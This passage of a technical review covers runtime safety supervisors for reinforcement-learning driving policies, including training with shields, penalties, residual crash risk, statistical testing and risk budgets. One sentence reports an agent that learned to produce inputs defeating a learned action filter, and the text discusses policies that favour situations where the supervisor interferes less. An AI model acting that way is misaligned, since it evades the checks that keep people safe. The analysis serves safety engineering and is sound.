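where B measures the remaining safety margin and γ, here, is the fraction of it that the car may use up in one step. With a margin of 5 m and γ = 0.1, the next step must leave at least 4.5 m. The car can approach the limit gradually, without sudden braking at the boundary. When no permitted action satisfies the condition, the supervisor still has to switch to a fallback, so practical systems often use filters for small corrections and full handovers for emergencies.

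Neither separate limits nor a filter helps if the policy keeps proposing the same bad manoeuvre. In the tests of *AutoAgent0* with braking as the only fallback, the system triggered a recovery 54 times per kilometre. Adding recovery manoeuvres reduced this to 20 times per kilometre, because the car more often got past the obstacle instead of repeatedly stopping in front of it. That is still a handover every 50 m, though the routes were deliberately difficult. A supervisor for public roads should count its interventions, and after a few in quick succession it should keep control and bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

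## Training the policy with the supervisor in place

A policy trained without a supervisor learns Q values for a car that carries out every action the policy chooses. Those values are wrong once a supervisor starts replacing some of the actions, and the policy may keep proposing a manoeuvre that the supervisor always stops. Training with the supervisor in place can prevent this, but what the policy learns depends on how the training program records each intervention.

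### Before or after the policy's choice

The simplest option is to add the supervisor to a finished policy. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) did this in four simulated driving tasks, and the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7% without retraining.

A policy trained without a supervisor can perform worse once one is added. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, rewarded a simulated drone for following a figure of eight whose outer edges lay just beyond the permitted area. A controller trained without the safety filter scored 222 out of a possible 250 on its own, but only 200 with the filter on, because it kept pushing against the limits. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a supervisor that waits until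 the last safe moment to intervene can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region. In simulations that included cruise control, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that adding the supervisor after training was more disruptive than training with it in place, because the finished policy may rely on an unsafe strategy that conflicts with the supervisor.

During training, the supervisor can act before or after the policy chooses an action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call these preemptive and post-posed shielding. A preemptive shield removes the unsafe actions and lets the policy choose from the rest. Li and Czarnecki's hand-written rule works this way, removing lane changes inside a junction. A post-posed shield replaces the policy's choice only if it is unsafe. The replacement can be any safe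 action or the safe action closest to the original, an approach that *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls action projection. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest that the policy rank actions and the shield take the highest-ranked safe one.

Removing unsafe actions before the policy chooses suits a policy with a short list of actions, since the supervisor has to check them all. It keeps training safe, but the policy never tries the removed actions, so their Q values are not corrected by experience. If the supervisor later fails to remove one of them, the policy may well choose it. If the supervisor instead replaces unsafe actions after the policy chooses, it needs only one check when the choice is safe. This also works with continuous steering and braking, where the actions can't be listed.

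### What an intervention teaches

Suppose a car is approaching a junction too fast. The policy proposes keeping its speed, the supervisor brakes instead, and the car crosses a little later. If braking at that point is worth 0.7 in future rewards, the training program can record the event in four ways:

| Record of the intervention | Q of keeping speed | Q of braking | Lesson for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
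| Outcome credited to keeping speed | 0.7 | 0.7 | Both actions are equally good |
| The same, with a penalty of 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | Brake without being told |
| Episode ends with a penalty of 1 | −1 | 0.7 | Brake without being told |
| Braking recorded as the policy's own action | Unchanged | 0.7 | Braking is good, but keeping speed may still look better |

In the first three rows, the policy learns the value of braking only when it selects that action itself. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss the first two rows and want the shield to stay on after training in both cases. Giving unsafe proposals full credit does not discourage the policy from making them, and a penalty discourages them but may not eliminate them.

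Recording the supervisor's action treats the supervisor as an expert driver. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the value estimator learn from the executed action. This requires an algorithm that can learn from another controller's decisions, such as Q-learning. The last row of the table shows the weakness of this method. If the initial value estimate for keeping speed is 0.9, the policy will propose keeping speed every time, the supervisor will brake every time, and no experience will correct the estimate. A separate penalty for the rejected proposal fixes this problem.

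The learning algorithm also affects whether the policy adapts to the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that the Q-learning objective leads to the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions, so the policy has no incentive to rely on the supervisor or evade it. Algorithms that use only total reward do create that incentive, and the resulting policy may favour situations in which the supervisor interferes less. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter, which is a good reason to keep neural networks out of the supervisor's check.

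Projection can also give different proposals the same reward. If the supervisor permits at most 1 m/s² of acceleration, proposals of 1.5 and 5 m/s² both become 1 m/s², so the policy can't learn that the second was much worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. In this example, the squares would be 0.25 for the first proposal and 16 for the second. This penalty worked best of those they tried.

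### Kamran and colleagues' intersection policy

Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, combined an early penalty with a supervisor that assumes the worst. Their simulated car merges or crosses at junctions where obstacles hide part of the traffic. Every 0.3 seconds the policy chooses a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of −1.5, 0 or 1.5 m/s³. The supervisor simulates the next 0.3 seconds under these assumptions:

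- On every crossing lane, a hidden vehicle is driving at maximum speed just beyond the visible stretch.
- Every visible vehicle on a crossing lane is accelerating to maximum speed, and the measurements of its distance and speed are wrong by three standard deviations.
- The vehicle ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane is braking to a standstill as hard as it can, with the same measurement errors.

The action passes if, after it, the ego vehicle could still stop more than 0.5 m before the conflict zone, where its path crosses the other lanes, or leave the zone with more than 0.5 seconds to spare. The same option must work for all crossing lanes.

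For example, suppose a 4 m long car travels at 8 m/s and can brake at a constant 4 m/s², so it needs 8 m to stop. A 4 m long conflict zone begins 10 m ahead. If the car keeps its speed for one step, 7.6 m remain, which is too little to stop. To clear the zone from there, it must travel 15.6 m, which takes 1.95 seconds, or 2.45 seconds with the required margin. A hidden vehicle approaching at 12 m/s would therefore have to be at least 29.4 m from the zone. If a parked van blocks the view beyond 25 m, the car could neither stop before the zone nor be guaranteed to clear it safely after that step, so the supervisor rejects the action now, while the car can still stop.

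The policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −λ for choosing an action that fails the test, and 0 otherwise. A failed test also ends the training episode, because the emergency manoeuvre may not be among the policy's three actions. The program keeps the unsafe action and its penalty in the record.

The size of λ determines how much risk of an intervention the policy accepts. Suppose that going now leads to an intervention with probability p and otherwise reaches the goal, while waiting is sure to reach the goal k steps later. Apart from the discounting common to both, going is worth 1 − (1 + λ)p and waiting is worth γᵏ, so the policy goes if

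p < (1 − γᵏ)/(1 + λ)

With γ = 0.99 and a wait of ten steps, or 3 seconds, the limit is 4.8% for λ = 1, 0.9% for λ = 10 and 0.09% for λ = 100. A small λ therefore produces a fast policy with many interventions, while a large λ produces a slow policy with few. No single λ suits all traffic, because p changes with the visibility and the other drivers. Also, p is the chance of an intervention under worst-case assumptions, so the policy is penalized for interventions even though most of them would not have been crashes.

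Kamran and colleagues kept λ at 1 and trained a second policy that chooses actions by CVaR, where a smaller α means more caution. They drew a new α at random for each training episode, so one network learned to act at every level of caution and an engineer can adjust α while the car is in use. They compared this policy with ordinary deep Q-learning and with a rule-based policy that takes the fastest action that passes the test.

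They measure interference as the sum of the squared emergency jerks per episode, so a single step at the maximum of 5 m/s³ adds 25. Each cell below gives the average crossing time and the interference. Cooperative drivers yield to the ego vehicle.

| Policy | Exact sensing, 30% cooperative | Noisy sensing, 30% cooperative | Noisy sensing, 70% cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 7.7 s, 84 | 7.8 s, 92 | 7.7 s, 103 |
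| Ordinary Q-learning | 20.0 s, 11 | 21.4 s, 14 | 21.3 s, 20 |
| CVaR, fastest α | 9.8 s, 25 | 8.8 s, 43 | 9.9 s, 33 |
| CVaR, most comfortable α | 11.7 s, 10 | 11.1 s, 26 | 12.2 s, 19 |

The headline results are 83% less interference than the rule-based policy and crossings 8 seconds faster than ordinary Q-learning, and the table broadly supports both. With the most comfortable α, interference is 72% to 88% lower than with the rules, and crossings are 8 to 10 seconds faster than with Q-learning. With this α, crossings also take 43% to 57% longer than with the rule-based policy, an increase Kamran and colleagues describe as slight. They picked the best of ten values of α after seeing the test results, so the results slightly overstate the method's performance.

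No policy collided in the 30 test scenarios, but 30 scenarios are too few to rule out a collision rate of several per cent. The training runs add little evidence about the emergency manoeuvre, because each episode ended where the manoeuvre would have begun.

### Relying on rescue, or hardly moving

A policy can perform well in training because the supervisor keeps saving it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence by switching the drone's filter off after training. The scores are again out of 250:

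| Weight of the correction penalty | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

The first three controllers look almost the same with the filter on, but the two with the smallest penalties can hardly fly the course without it. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 removes most of the dependence on the filter and lowers the score by less than 2%, although the results without the filter varied widely at a weight of 10. Even the controllers with large penalties broke the safety limits when they flew alone, so an unchanged score doesn't mean that the supervisor is unnecessary.

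Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't regard a policy's dependence on the filter as a problem if the filter always stays on. This is less convincing for a car, because its supervisor may misjudge a situation and its passengers notice every emergency manoeuvre. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) trains a policy for lane changes and reduces the teacher's involvement as the policy becomes safer. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and use, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. A car that will always carry a supervisor should train with it to the end, because withdrawing it would again leave the policy unprepared for interventions. A penalty during training can limit the policy's dependence on the supervisor.

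If the penalty is too large, the policy may instead learn to stand still before it learns to cross. Under Kamran and colleagues' reward, a car that never moves never triggers the supervisor and earns 0. Crossing is better only if p is below 1/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 but 1% for λ = 100. An untrained policy acts almost at random and will cause interventions far more often than that.

In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore increase the weight of the estimated risk gradually during training. Their supervisor intervenes when the weighted risk exceeds a limit, so it intervenes less readily at first. When it does intervene, the program stores the corrected action as if the policy had chosen it. On a simulated motorway, the supervisor reduced the collision rate from 0.07% to 0.03%,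 while the average speed barely changed, from 12.7 to 12.6 m/s. The collision rates must use a unit smaller than an episode, perhaps a time step, because one collision in the 500 test episodes (100 for each of five training runs) would be 0.2%. They therefore aren't comparable with collisions per crossing.

The supervisor may also be the reason a car hardly moves. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a loose definition of safety can make standing still the only action a program can verify at an urban intersection. In that case, changing λ won't help. Engineers can recognise the problem by logging how many actions pass the check at each step.

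Three measurements together distinguish these faults from competent driving:

| Policy | Interventions per crossing | Crossing time | Supervisor switched off, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on rescue | Many | Short | Many more crashes |
| Hardly moves | Few | Long, or time runs out | Few crashes, still slow |
| Drives competently | Few | Short | Little change |

Reward alone can be a poor measure of safety. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward in a simple simulated world but kept slipping into lava throughout training. Interventions should also be counted per crossing, because a rate per minute favours slow policies. One intervention per crossing is nearly eight a minute for a car that crosses in 7.7 seconds, but only three a minute for one that takes 20 seconds.

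### What provably safe reinforcement learning proves

Krasowski distinguishes three degrees of assurance. A soft constraint, such as the penalty λ, makes unsafe behaviour less likely, a probabilistic guarantee limits how likely it is, and a hard guarantee rules it out. Provably safe reinforcement learning aims for hard guarantees by checking every action during training and use. As in Simplex, the proof covers the car's behaviour and not the policy itself, so it no longer applies when the supervisor is off.

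In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff use a supervisor that computes with the reachable sets of other vehicles to change the policy's planned path to the closest safe one. The supervisor keeps the car in what they call an invariably safe set, which contains only states outside the inevitable failure set.

Such a proof needs a formal definition of safety and a model of the car and its surroundings. Wang and Althoff assume that other road users follow the traffic rules, and say engineers should check the car's model against recordings of the real vehicle. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same kind of condition explicit in the game between controller and environment that they solve to calculate the shield. If the environment does something the model excludes, the controller wins by definition, so the proof doesn't cover that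 case.

By this standard, worst-case assumptions aren't enough. In their survey, Wang and Althoff list an intersection method that matches Kamran and colleagues' as having no formal guarantee, because a constant safety gap is not formally correct.

The guarantee need not lower the policy's final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a suitable filter can eventually do as well as one whose training accounts for the safety limits. The proof covers long-run performance, but the drone experiments suggest that training can also be faster. With filtering, safe starting positions and a correction penalty, the drone broke its limits in 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% or more without them. Each step took about five times as long to compute, yet the fastest of these controllers reached 80% of its final score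 seven times sooner than the fastest conventional one.

If no reliable model exists, the program can estimate one, but the guarantee is then weaker. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its model from experience and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes, using pessimistic estimates by default. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) learns how safe whole manoeuvres are instead of single actions. In the city simulator LogiCity, this led to fewer violations than shielding single actions or penalising unsafe ones, but the method has not yet been tested in a more realistic driving simulator.

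### Limits that adapt

A fixed λ or a fixed safety limit fits some traffic better than other traffic, so two studies from 2026 adjust these values automatically. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, adapt λ during training. They estimate from recorded extreme driving whether a car can still avoid both the obstacle and a skid, and penalize the policy when it can't. The penalty's weight, λ, rises while the average penalty is above a set limit and can fall again afterwards, so nobody has to tune it by hand. On slippery surfaces, in simulation and with a real vehicle, the policy reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the methods they compared it with. This is still a soft constraint, because nothing overrides the policy.

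Tomashevskiy instead adapts the supervisor's limit while the car is driving. Each action has a safety cost based on how close the car gets to other vehicles, and the whole trip has a budget. The limit for the next action is

τ = g × (remaining budget)/(remaining steps)

where g lies between 0 and 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first limit is 0.1 in quiet traffic and 0.05 if g is one half. If the car has used only 2 of the 10 after 50 steps, the limit in quiet traffic rises to 0.16. The car may then drive closer to others because it has been careful so far, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

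In normal operation, using up the budget does not tighten the limit, although Tomashevskiy expects it to. An action within the limit uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget, so the share for each later step stays the same or grows. The share shrinks only if an action exceeds the limit, which the proof rules out by assuming that an acceptable fallback always exists. Any tightening in normal operation therefore comes from the traffic factor g. Tomashevskiy compared the adaptive supervisor with no supervisor, not with a fixed-limit one, so how much g contributed to the fall in collisions from 8.2% to 0.7% is unknown.

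## Calculating the risk that remains

A policy that drives with a supervisor will still have some crashes, regardless of how it was trained. Neither the overlap rate nor the intervention rate measures how many. The calculation has to include both crashes that happen even though the supervisor detected an overlap and crashes in which it detected none.

### Crashes with and without a registered overlap

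Every crash belongs to exactly one of these two groups, so the residual risk is the sum of their rates:

R = fq + u

- R is the crash rate with the supervisor in place.
- f is how often the supervisor registers an overlap, actual or predicted.
- q is the probability that a registered overlap ends in a crash.
- u is the rate of crashes without a registered overlap.

In theory u should be zero, because areas that contain the footprints always overlap before a crash. But the supervisor draws its areas around detected objects, at their measured positions. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the supervisor draws no area and registers no overlap. It also draws no area around a fallen tree if the designer provided areas only for road users.

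A supervisor can also register a false overlap. If it brakes hard because of a stray reflection, the car behind may run into the vehicle. That crash belongs in fq, because the supervisor registered an overlap and acted on it. So f must count every registered overlap, real or false, and q must include the crashes that the fallback causes. Engineers also need a fixed window for each overlap, for instance until ten seconds after the policy regains control, so that they count each crash once.

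Here is an invented example. A car registers one overlap per 2,000 km, or 500 per million km. One overlap in 500 ends in a crash, which makes one crash per million km. Another crash happens every 5 million km without a registered overlap, which adds 0.2 per million km:

R = 500 × 1/500 + 0.2 = 1.2 crashes per million km

A perfect fallback would reduce this to 0.2. Going lower would require better detection.

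The formula doesn't show whether the supervisor helps, because many of the 499 overlaps that end safely may have done so without it. If one overlap in ten would have become a crash without an intervention, the supervisor cuts the crash rate from 50.2 to 1.2 per million km. If only one in 1,000 would have, the supervisor raises the rate from 0.7 to 1.2. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) calls this difference the safety gain, which can be negative.

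To estimate how much a monitor improves safety, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without its interventions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that the estimate depends on the model used for this, particularly on how it simulates other drivers' reactions. They also warn against logs that record failures without distinguishing missed dangers from needless interventions, because even an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

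### How much driving a claim takes

If each overlap has the same probability q of ending in a crash, independently of the others, the chance of n overlaps without a crash is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − q) is about −q for small q. This is the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n. The confidence refers to the test procedure. If the true probability were 3/n or higher, a clean run of that length would happen at most 5% of the time.

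Showing that q is below 1 in 500 therefore takes about 1,500 overlaps without a crash, or 3 million km for the car in the example. If one overlap ends in a crash, the number needed rises to about 2,370. After a run without crashes, the value to use in the formula is 1/500, even though the measured failure rate is zero. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) similarly recommends using a bound on a learned component's error in new situations instead of its measured error.

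A better policy makes the supervisor harder to test. If the policy causes a tenth as many overlaps per km, collecting the same 1,500 overlaps takes 30 million km of driving. However, the longer drive lowers the upper limit on fq from 1 crash per million km to 0.1.

The rule also applies to crashes without a registered overlap. Showing that their rate, u, is below one per 5 million km takes 15 million km without such a crash. By contrast, 2.5 million km without any crash would show that the total rate is below 1.2 per million km. Splitting the risk into two terms therefore reduces the driving needed only if engineers have other evidence about what the sensors miss and can test interventions without waiting for them to arise on the road.

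A supervisor also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass such a test. One with a true failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would have only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 overlaps without a crash. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, calculate sample sizes that allow for some failures. Suppose an obstacle detector has a true failure probability of 1 in 2,000, and its makers want to show that the probability is below 1 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence, they need 19,439 samples, compared with the 3,000 that the rule of three gives for a test with no failures.

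The tests must also be independent. A supervisor that checks ten times a second makes 20 decisions during a two-second overlap, but these count as one test because whatever hides a pedestrian in one check will probably hide them in the next. The software must stay the same as well. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test driving supports a reliability claim only for the version that did the driving, so the count of tests restarts whenever the policy is retrained.

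In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) accept that road testing alone would need infeasible distances to show very low accident rates. They propose conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what engineers already know and interprets that prior knowledge in the least favourable way. Suppose that before testing, the engineers in the example are 90% sure that q is at most 1 in 5,000. The least favourable version of that belief puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 5,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 500. About 415 overlaps without a crash are then enough for 95% confidence that q is at most 1 in 500, which takes nearly three quarters less driving than without the method. If the engineers are only 50% sure, they need about 1,630 overlaps, which is more than without the method. *Assessing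 Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also finds that prior knowledge helps a great deal when the design justifies strong expectations of safety. Such expectations are much easier to justify for a simple, verified fallback than for a neural network.

### When simulation can replace driving

A simulator can produce 1,500 overlaps overnight. For the result to say anything about q, the simulated overlaps must occur in the same proportions as on the road. Suppose nine overlaps in ten are cars cutting in, with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and the tenth is a pedestrian stepping out, with 1 in 100. Then

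q = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019

or about 1 in 526. A test with equal numbers of both would give 0.0055, almost three times as much. Tests that concentrate on difficult cases are still usable if engineers weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in traffic.

The simulator must also produce the right outcomes. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) propose checking, with a stated confidence, that the failure rates measured on the road and in simulation differ by less than a set tolerance. In their invented example, near misses count as failures, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the confidence is 95%.

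| Test | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 17 of 500 | 3.4% | – |
| Simulator | 45 of 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Same simulator, more runs | 102 of 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 of 2,000 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes, and 50,000 further runs give a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. This range applies only to the simulator, and the rate on the road could still be about 2 points higher.

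For a supervisor that fails once in 500 overlaps, a tolerance of 2 percentage points is useless because it is ten times the failure probability. A tolerance of 0.1 points would require about 7,700 real overlaps for the comparison, while 1,500 would be enough to test the supervisor directly. In a smaller sample of 500 real overlaps, there is a 37% chance that the supervisor never fails, and a simulator that wrongly never produces a crash would then match the road data perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also want evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development.

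Simulation can therefore replace most of the driving needed for q if engineers copy the overlaps from road recordings and separately validate the factors that decide their outcome, such as braking distance, detection delay and the reactions of other drivers. Engineers can measure these factors in every real intervention, whether or not it ends in a crash. Simulation can't replace driving for f, which depends on real traffic. Simulation is weakest for u, because a simulator that gives the supervisor every object's true position never produces a missed pedestrian, and one with simulated sensors reproduces only the misses that its designers thought of.

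### A better policy and a less effective supervisor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) argue in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that the remaining risk can't be reliably calculated by measuring the supervisor's failure probability once and multiplying it by each new policy's overlap rate. As a policy improves, it may learn to handle the situations that the supervisor also handles well, so that most of the few it still gets wrong are ones the supervisor also gets wrong.

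They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one car at five stages of its training. The supervisor used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and braked when an obstacle came too close. Each version of the car drove 2,400 test scenarios without the supervisor. The researchers then replayed the recorded runs and enabled the brakes for the last two seconds before each crash. Coverage is the share of crashes that the supervisor prevented, so

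crash rate = crash rate without the supervisor × (1 − coverage)

Coverage counts undetected hazards and failed braking together, which R = fq + u keeps apart.

From the second stage of training to the fifth, the car's crash rate without the supervisor in normal traffic fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per km, but coverage also fell, from 76% to 57%. With the supervisor on, the crash rate rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125 per km. Averaged over four levels of traffic, it rose from 0.154 to 0.174. Assuming that coverage stayed the same would have led to a predicted average rate of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

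These cars crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues don't suggest that the figures apply to real vehicles. They present the figures as proof that the effect exists, so a safety argument can't assume that it doesn't. The test also left out crashes that the supervisor might cause, because the supervisor could brake only when a crash was already imminent.

The same thing could happen to the car in the invented example. Suppose a new policy reduces the overlaps from 500 to 50 per million km. If q stays at 1 in 500, the total falls from 1.2 to 0.3 crashes per million km. If the remaining overlaps are so difficult that one in 50 ends in a crash, the total is still 1.2. Engineers therefore have to measure q again for each new policy.

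### When one cause defeats both

A similar mistake is to multiply the failure rates of the policy and supervisor as if their failures were independent. Suppose the policy fails to respond in time to one pedestrian in 10,000, and the supervisor, tested separately, to one in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one pedestrian in 10 million for whom both fail.

Now suppose that both rely on the same camera, and that it misses one pedestrian in 20,000 completely. This one cause accounts for half of the policy's failures and a twentieth of the supervisor's, so both systems still have the failure rates that their separate tests found. But they now fail together at least once in 20,000 pedestrians, 500 times as often as the multiplication suggests. The correct formula is

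P(both fail) = P(policy fails) × P(supervisor fails, given that the policy has failed)

In this case the last probability is about one half rather than one in 1,000. Using the product fq avoids this mistake as long as q is estimated from overlaps that occurred with this policy. The missed pedestrians aren't counted in q, because no overlap was registered. They belong in u, and a test limited to interventions won't detect them.

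If nothing is known about how two failures are related, the only safe upper limit on the probability of both happening is the smaller of their individual probabilities, here one in 10,000. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use this limit for repeated measurements by one sensor. In their simplified model, a car drives along a straight road at constant speed and must stop for stationary objects. Its sensors estimate the distance several times as it approaches an object, and one good estimate is enough to trigger the brakes. If each of three estimates fails with probability 1%, treating them as independent gives one missed object in a million. But consecutive images are very similar, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the lowest single failure probability, which is still 1%. To prove that a car is *not* safe enough, they instead assume independence, because that assumption favours the car.

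Their calculation for the whole car has the same form as fq. If there is less than one object per 100 km, and the car fails to brake for fewer than one in 1,000, it has less than one collision per 100,000 km. The failure probability has to apply to a typical object on that road, so a laboratory test with large, well-lit boxes would not be enough. If each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, the result holds with at least 90%. The example leaves out following traffic, so it counts no harm from needless braking.

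Designers can make shared failures rarer by giving the supervisor its own sensors. IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor, according to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020). Even with separate sensors, designers need separate evidence for the combined failure rate, because fog and darkness can affect several kinds of sensor.

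### Proofs, test results and risk budgets

Instead of estimating the risk, some methods promise to keep it below a limit. They limit different things:

| Method | What it limits | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Whether certain crashes can happen at all | Unlimited | Every assumption holds |
| Statistical bound from tests | Crash probability per overlap or km, at a stated confidence | As long as the software and traffic stay the same | The tests are independent and representative |
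| Risk budget | The sum of the crash probabilities predicted while driving | One trip or a stated time | The predictions are correct and an emergency stop is available |

A proof such as the one for RSS doesn't show how often its assumptions fail. If another driver brakes harder than assumed in one overlap out of 1,000, q can be as high as 1 in 1,000 even though the proof is correct.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* replaces the worst-case assumption with a probability. Its supervisor forbids an action if the ego vehicle's predicted region would overlap another car's, and the guarantee limits the chance that the other car leaves its predicted region. This limit comes from Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/k² of any distribution lies k or more standard deviations from the mean. Only errors towards the ego vehicle matter, so the paper halves the bound to 1/(2k²),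 which assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely. For several cars, it adds the probabilities.

In the paper's example, the region extends 15 m from the predicted position. The other driver deliberately moves up to 8 m away from the danger, and random errors have a standard deviation of 3 m. The random error would have to reach 23 m, or 7.7 standard deviations, so the limit on the risk is about 0.85% per car and 4.3% for five cars. If the driver moved 8 m towards the danger instead, the limit would be 9.2% per car. The paper rules this out by assuming that drivers want to avoid a crash.

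Because Chebyshev's inequality holds for almost any distribution, it is far too weak for the risks that matter on a road. Limiting the probability to one in a million would take a margin of 707 standard deviations, more than 2 km in this example. With a normal distribution, 4.8 standard deviations would be enough, but a modest sample cannot confirm that such rare errors follow a normal distribution. The test results are more informative than the inequality, as the supervisor allowed no collisions in 20,000 training runs. By the rule of three, this implies fewer than one collision in about 6,700 runs, though only for simulated drivers.

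In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) derive statistical bounds on the probability that a learned policy will behave unsafely, without a model of its surroundings. They record many runs, label each one safe or unsafe, and calculate upper and lower limits on that probability at a chosen confidence level. If the limits are far apart, they train the policy further in the situations whose safety is in doubt. The method assumes that the recorded runs are representative of later use, which is hard to ensure in traffic.

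### Spending a risk budget

A risk budget has to cover the whole trip, because limiting the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) calculates how likely a mobile robot is to overlap with a pedestrian's predicted position at each of the next 20 time steps. The robot may follow a plan if the highest of these probabilities is below 5%, and brakes as hard as it can if no plan qualifies. If the collision risks at the 20 steps were independent and each just below 5%, the probability of a collision within those four seconds would be nearly 64%. The real risk is usually far lower, because most steps carry hardly any, but the 5% limit doesn't guarantee this.

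*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a racetrack example to show that even with a risk limit on each whole plan, the total risk can exceed that limit. Two bends each carry a 10% risk of a crash at high speed and none at low speed, and the limit is 10% per plan. The car plans to take the first bend fast and the second slowly. If it gets through the first, it makes a new plan, again with a 10% limit, and takes the second bend fast as well. The total risk is 10% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%.

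Their remedy is to deduct risk as the car uses it. The aim is to keep the probability of a crash within T time steps below

ρ₀ + δT

where ρ₀ is the initial budget and δ the allowance added at each step. Before each step, the planner looks for a plan whose predicted risk fits the remaining budget, including the risk of an emergency stop along the way. It then deducts the crash probability of the next step and that of an emergency stop immediately afterwards. If no plan fits, the car makes the emergency stop, whose risk the planner has already deducted. The deductions can never exceed the budget, and the probability of any crash is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so the total stays within the limit. On the racetrack, the first bend would use up the budget and the car would have to take the second one slowly.

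In 1,000 simulated trials with two bus-sized vehicles at a junction, the method had a collision rate of 1.0% with a budget of 1%. A less cautious planner without a running budget had a rate of 1.5%, but the difference between 10 and 15 collisions could be due to chance. The other vehicle's movements came from the same model that the planner used to predict them, so the trials tested the risk accounting but not the accuracy of the predictions. Huang and colleagues also tried a budget of one in a million and saw no collisions in 1,000 trials. By the rule of three, that result shows only that the rate was below 0.3%, a limit 3,000 times the budget.

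The budget counts a stationary car as safe, so it doesn't include the risk that another vehicle hits the car after an emergency stop. A supervisor for road traffic would have to add that risk. The allowance δ also needs care, because it accumulates with each step. In a demonstration with a real lorry and virtual traffic, δ was one in a million per step. If a step lasts one second, that permits a crash probability of 0.36% per hour, or about one crash in 280 hours.

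A budget requires a crash probability for every situation, which a neural network can learn to estimate. Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch (2024), in *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning*, trained a network to give 20 probabilities, one for a collision within 0.1 seconds, one for a collision within 0.2 seconds, and so on up to 2 seconds. The training method is similar to Q-learning. The network's estimate for the next 2 seconds, for example, should match what happens in the next 0.1 seconds plus its estimate for the 1.9 seconds after that. Training used 2,000 simulated drives, 744 of which ended in a collision.

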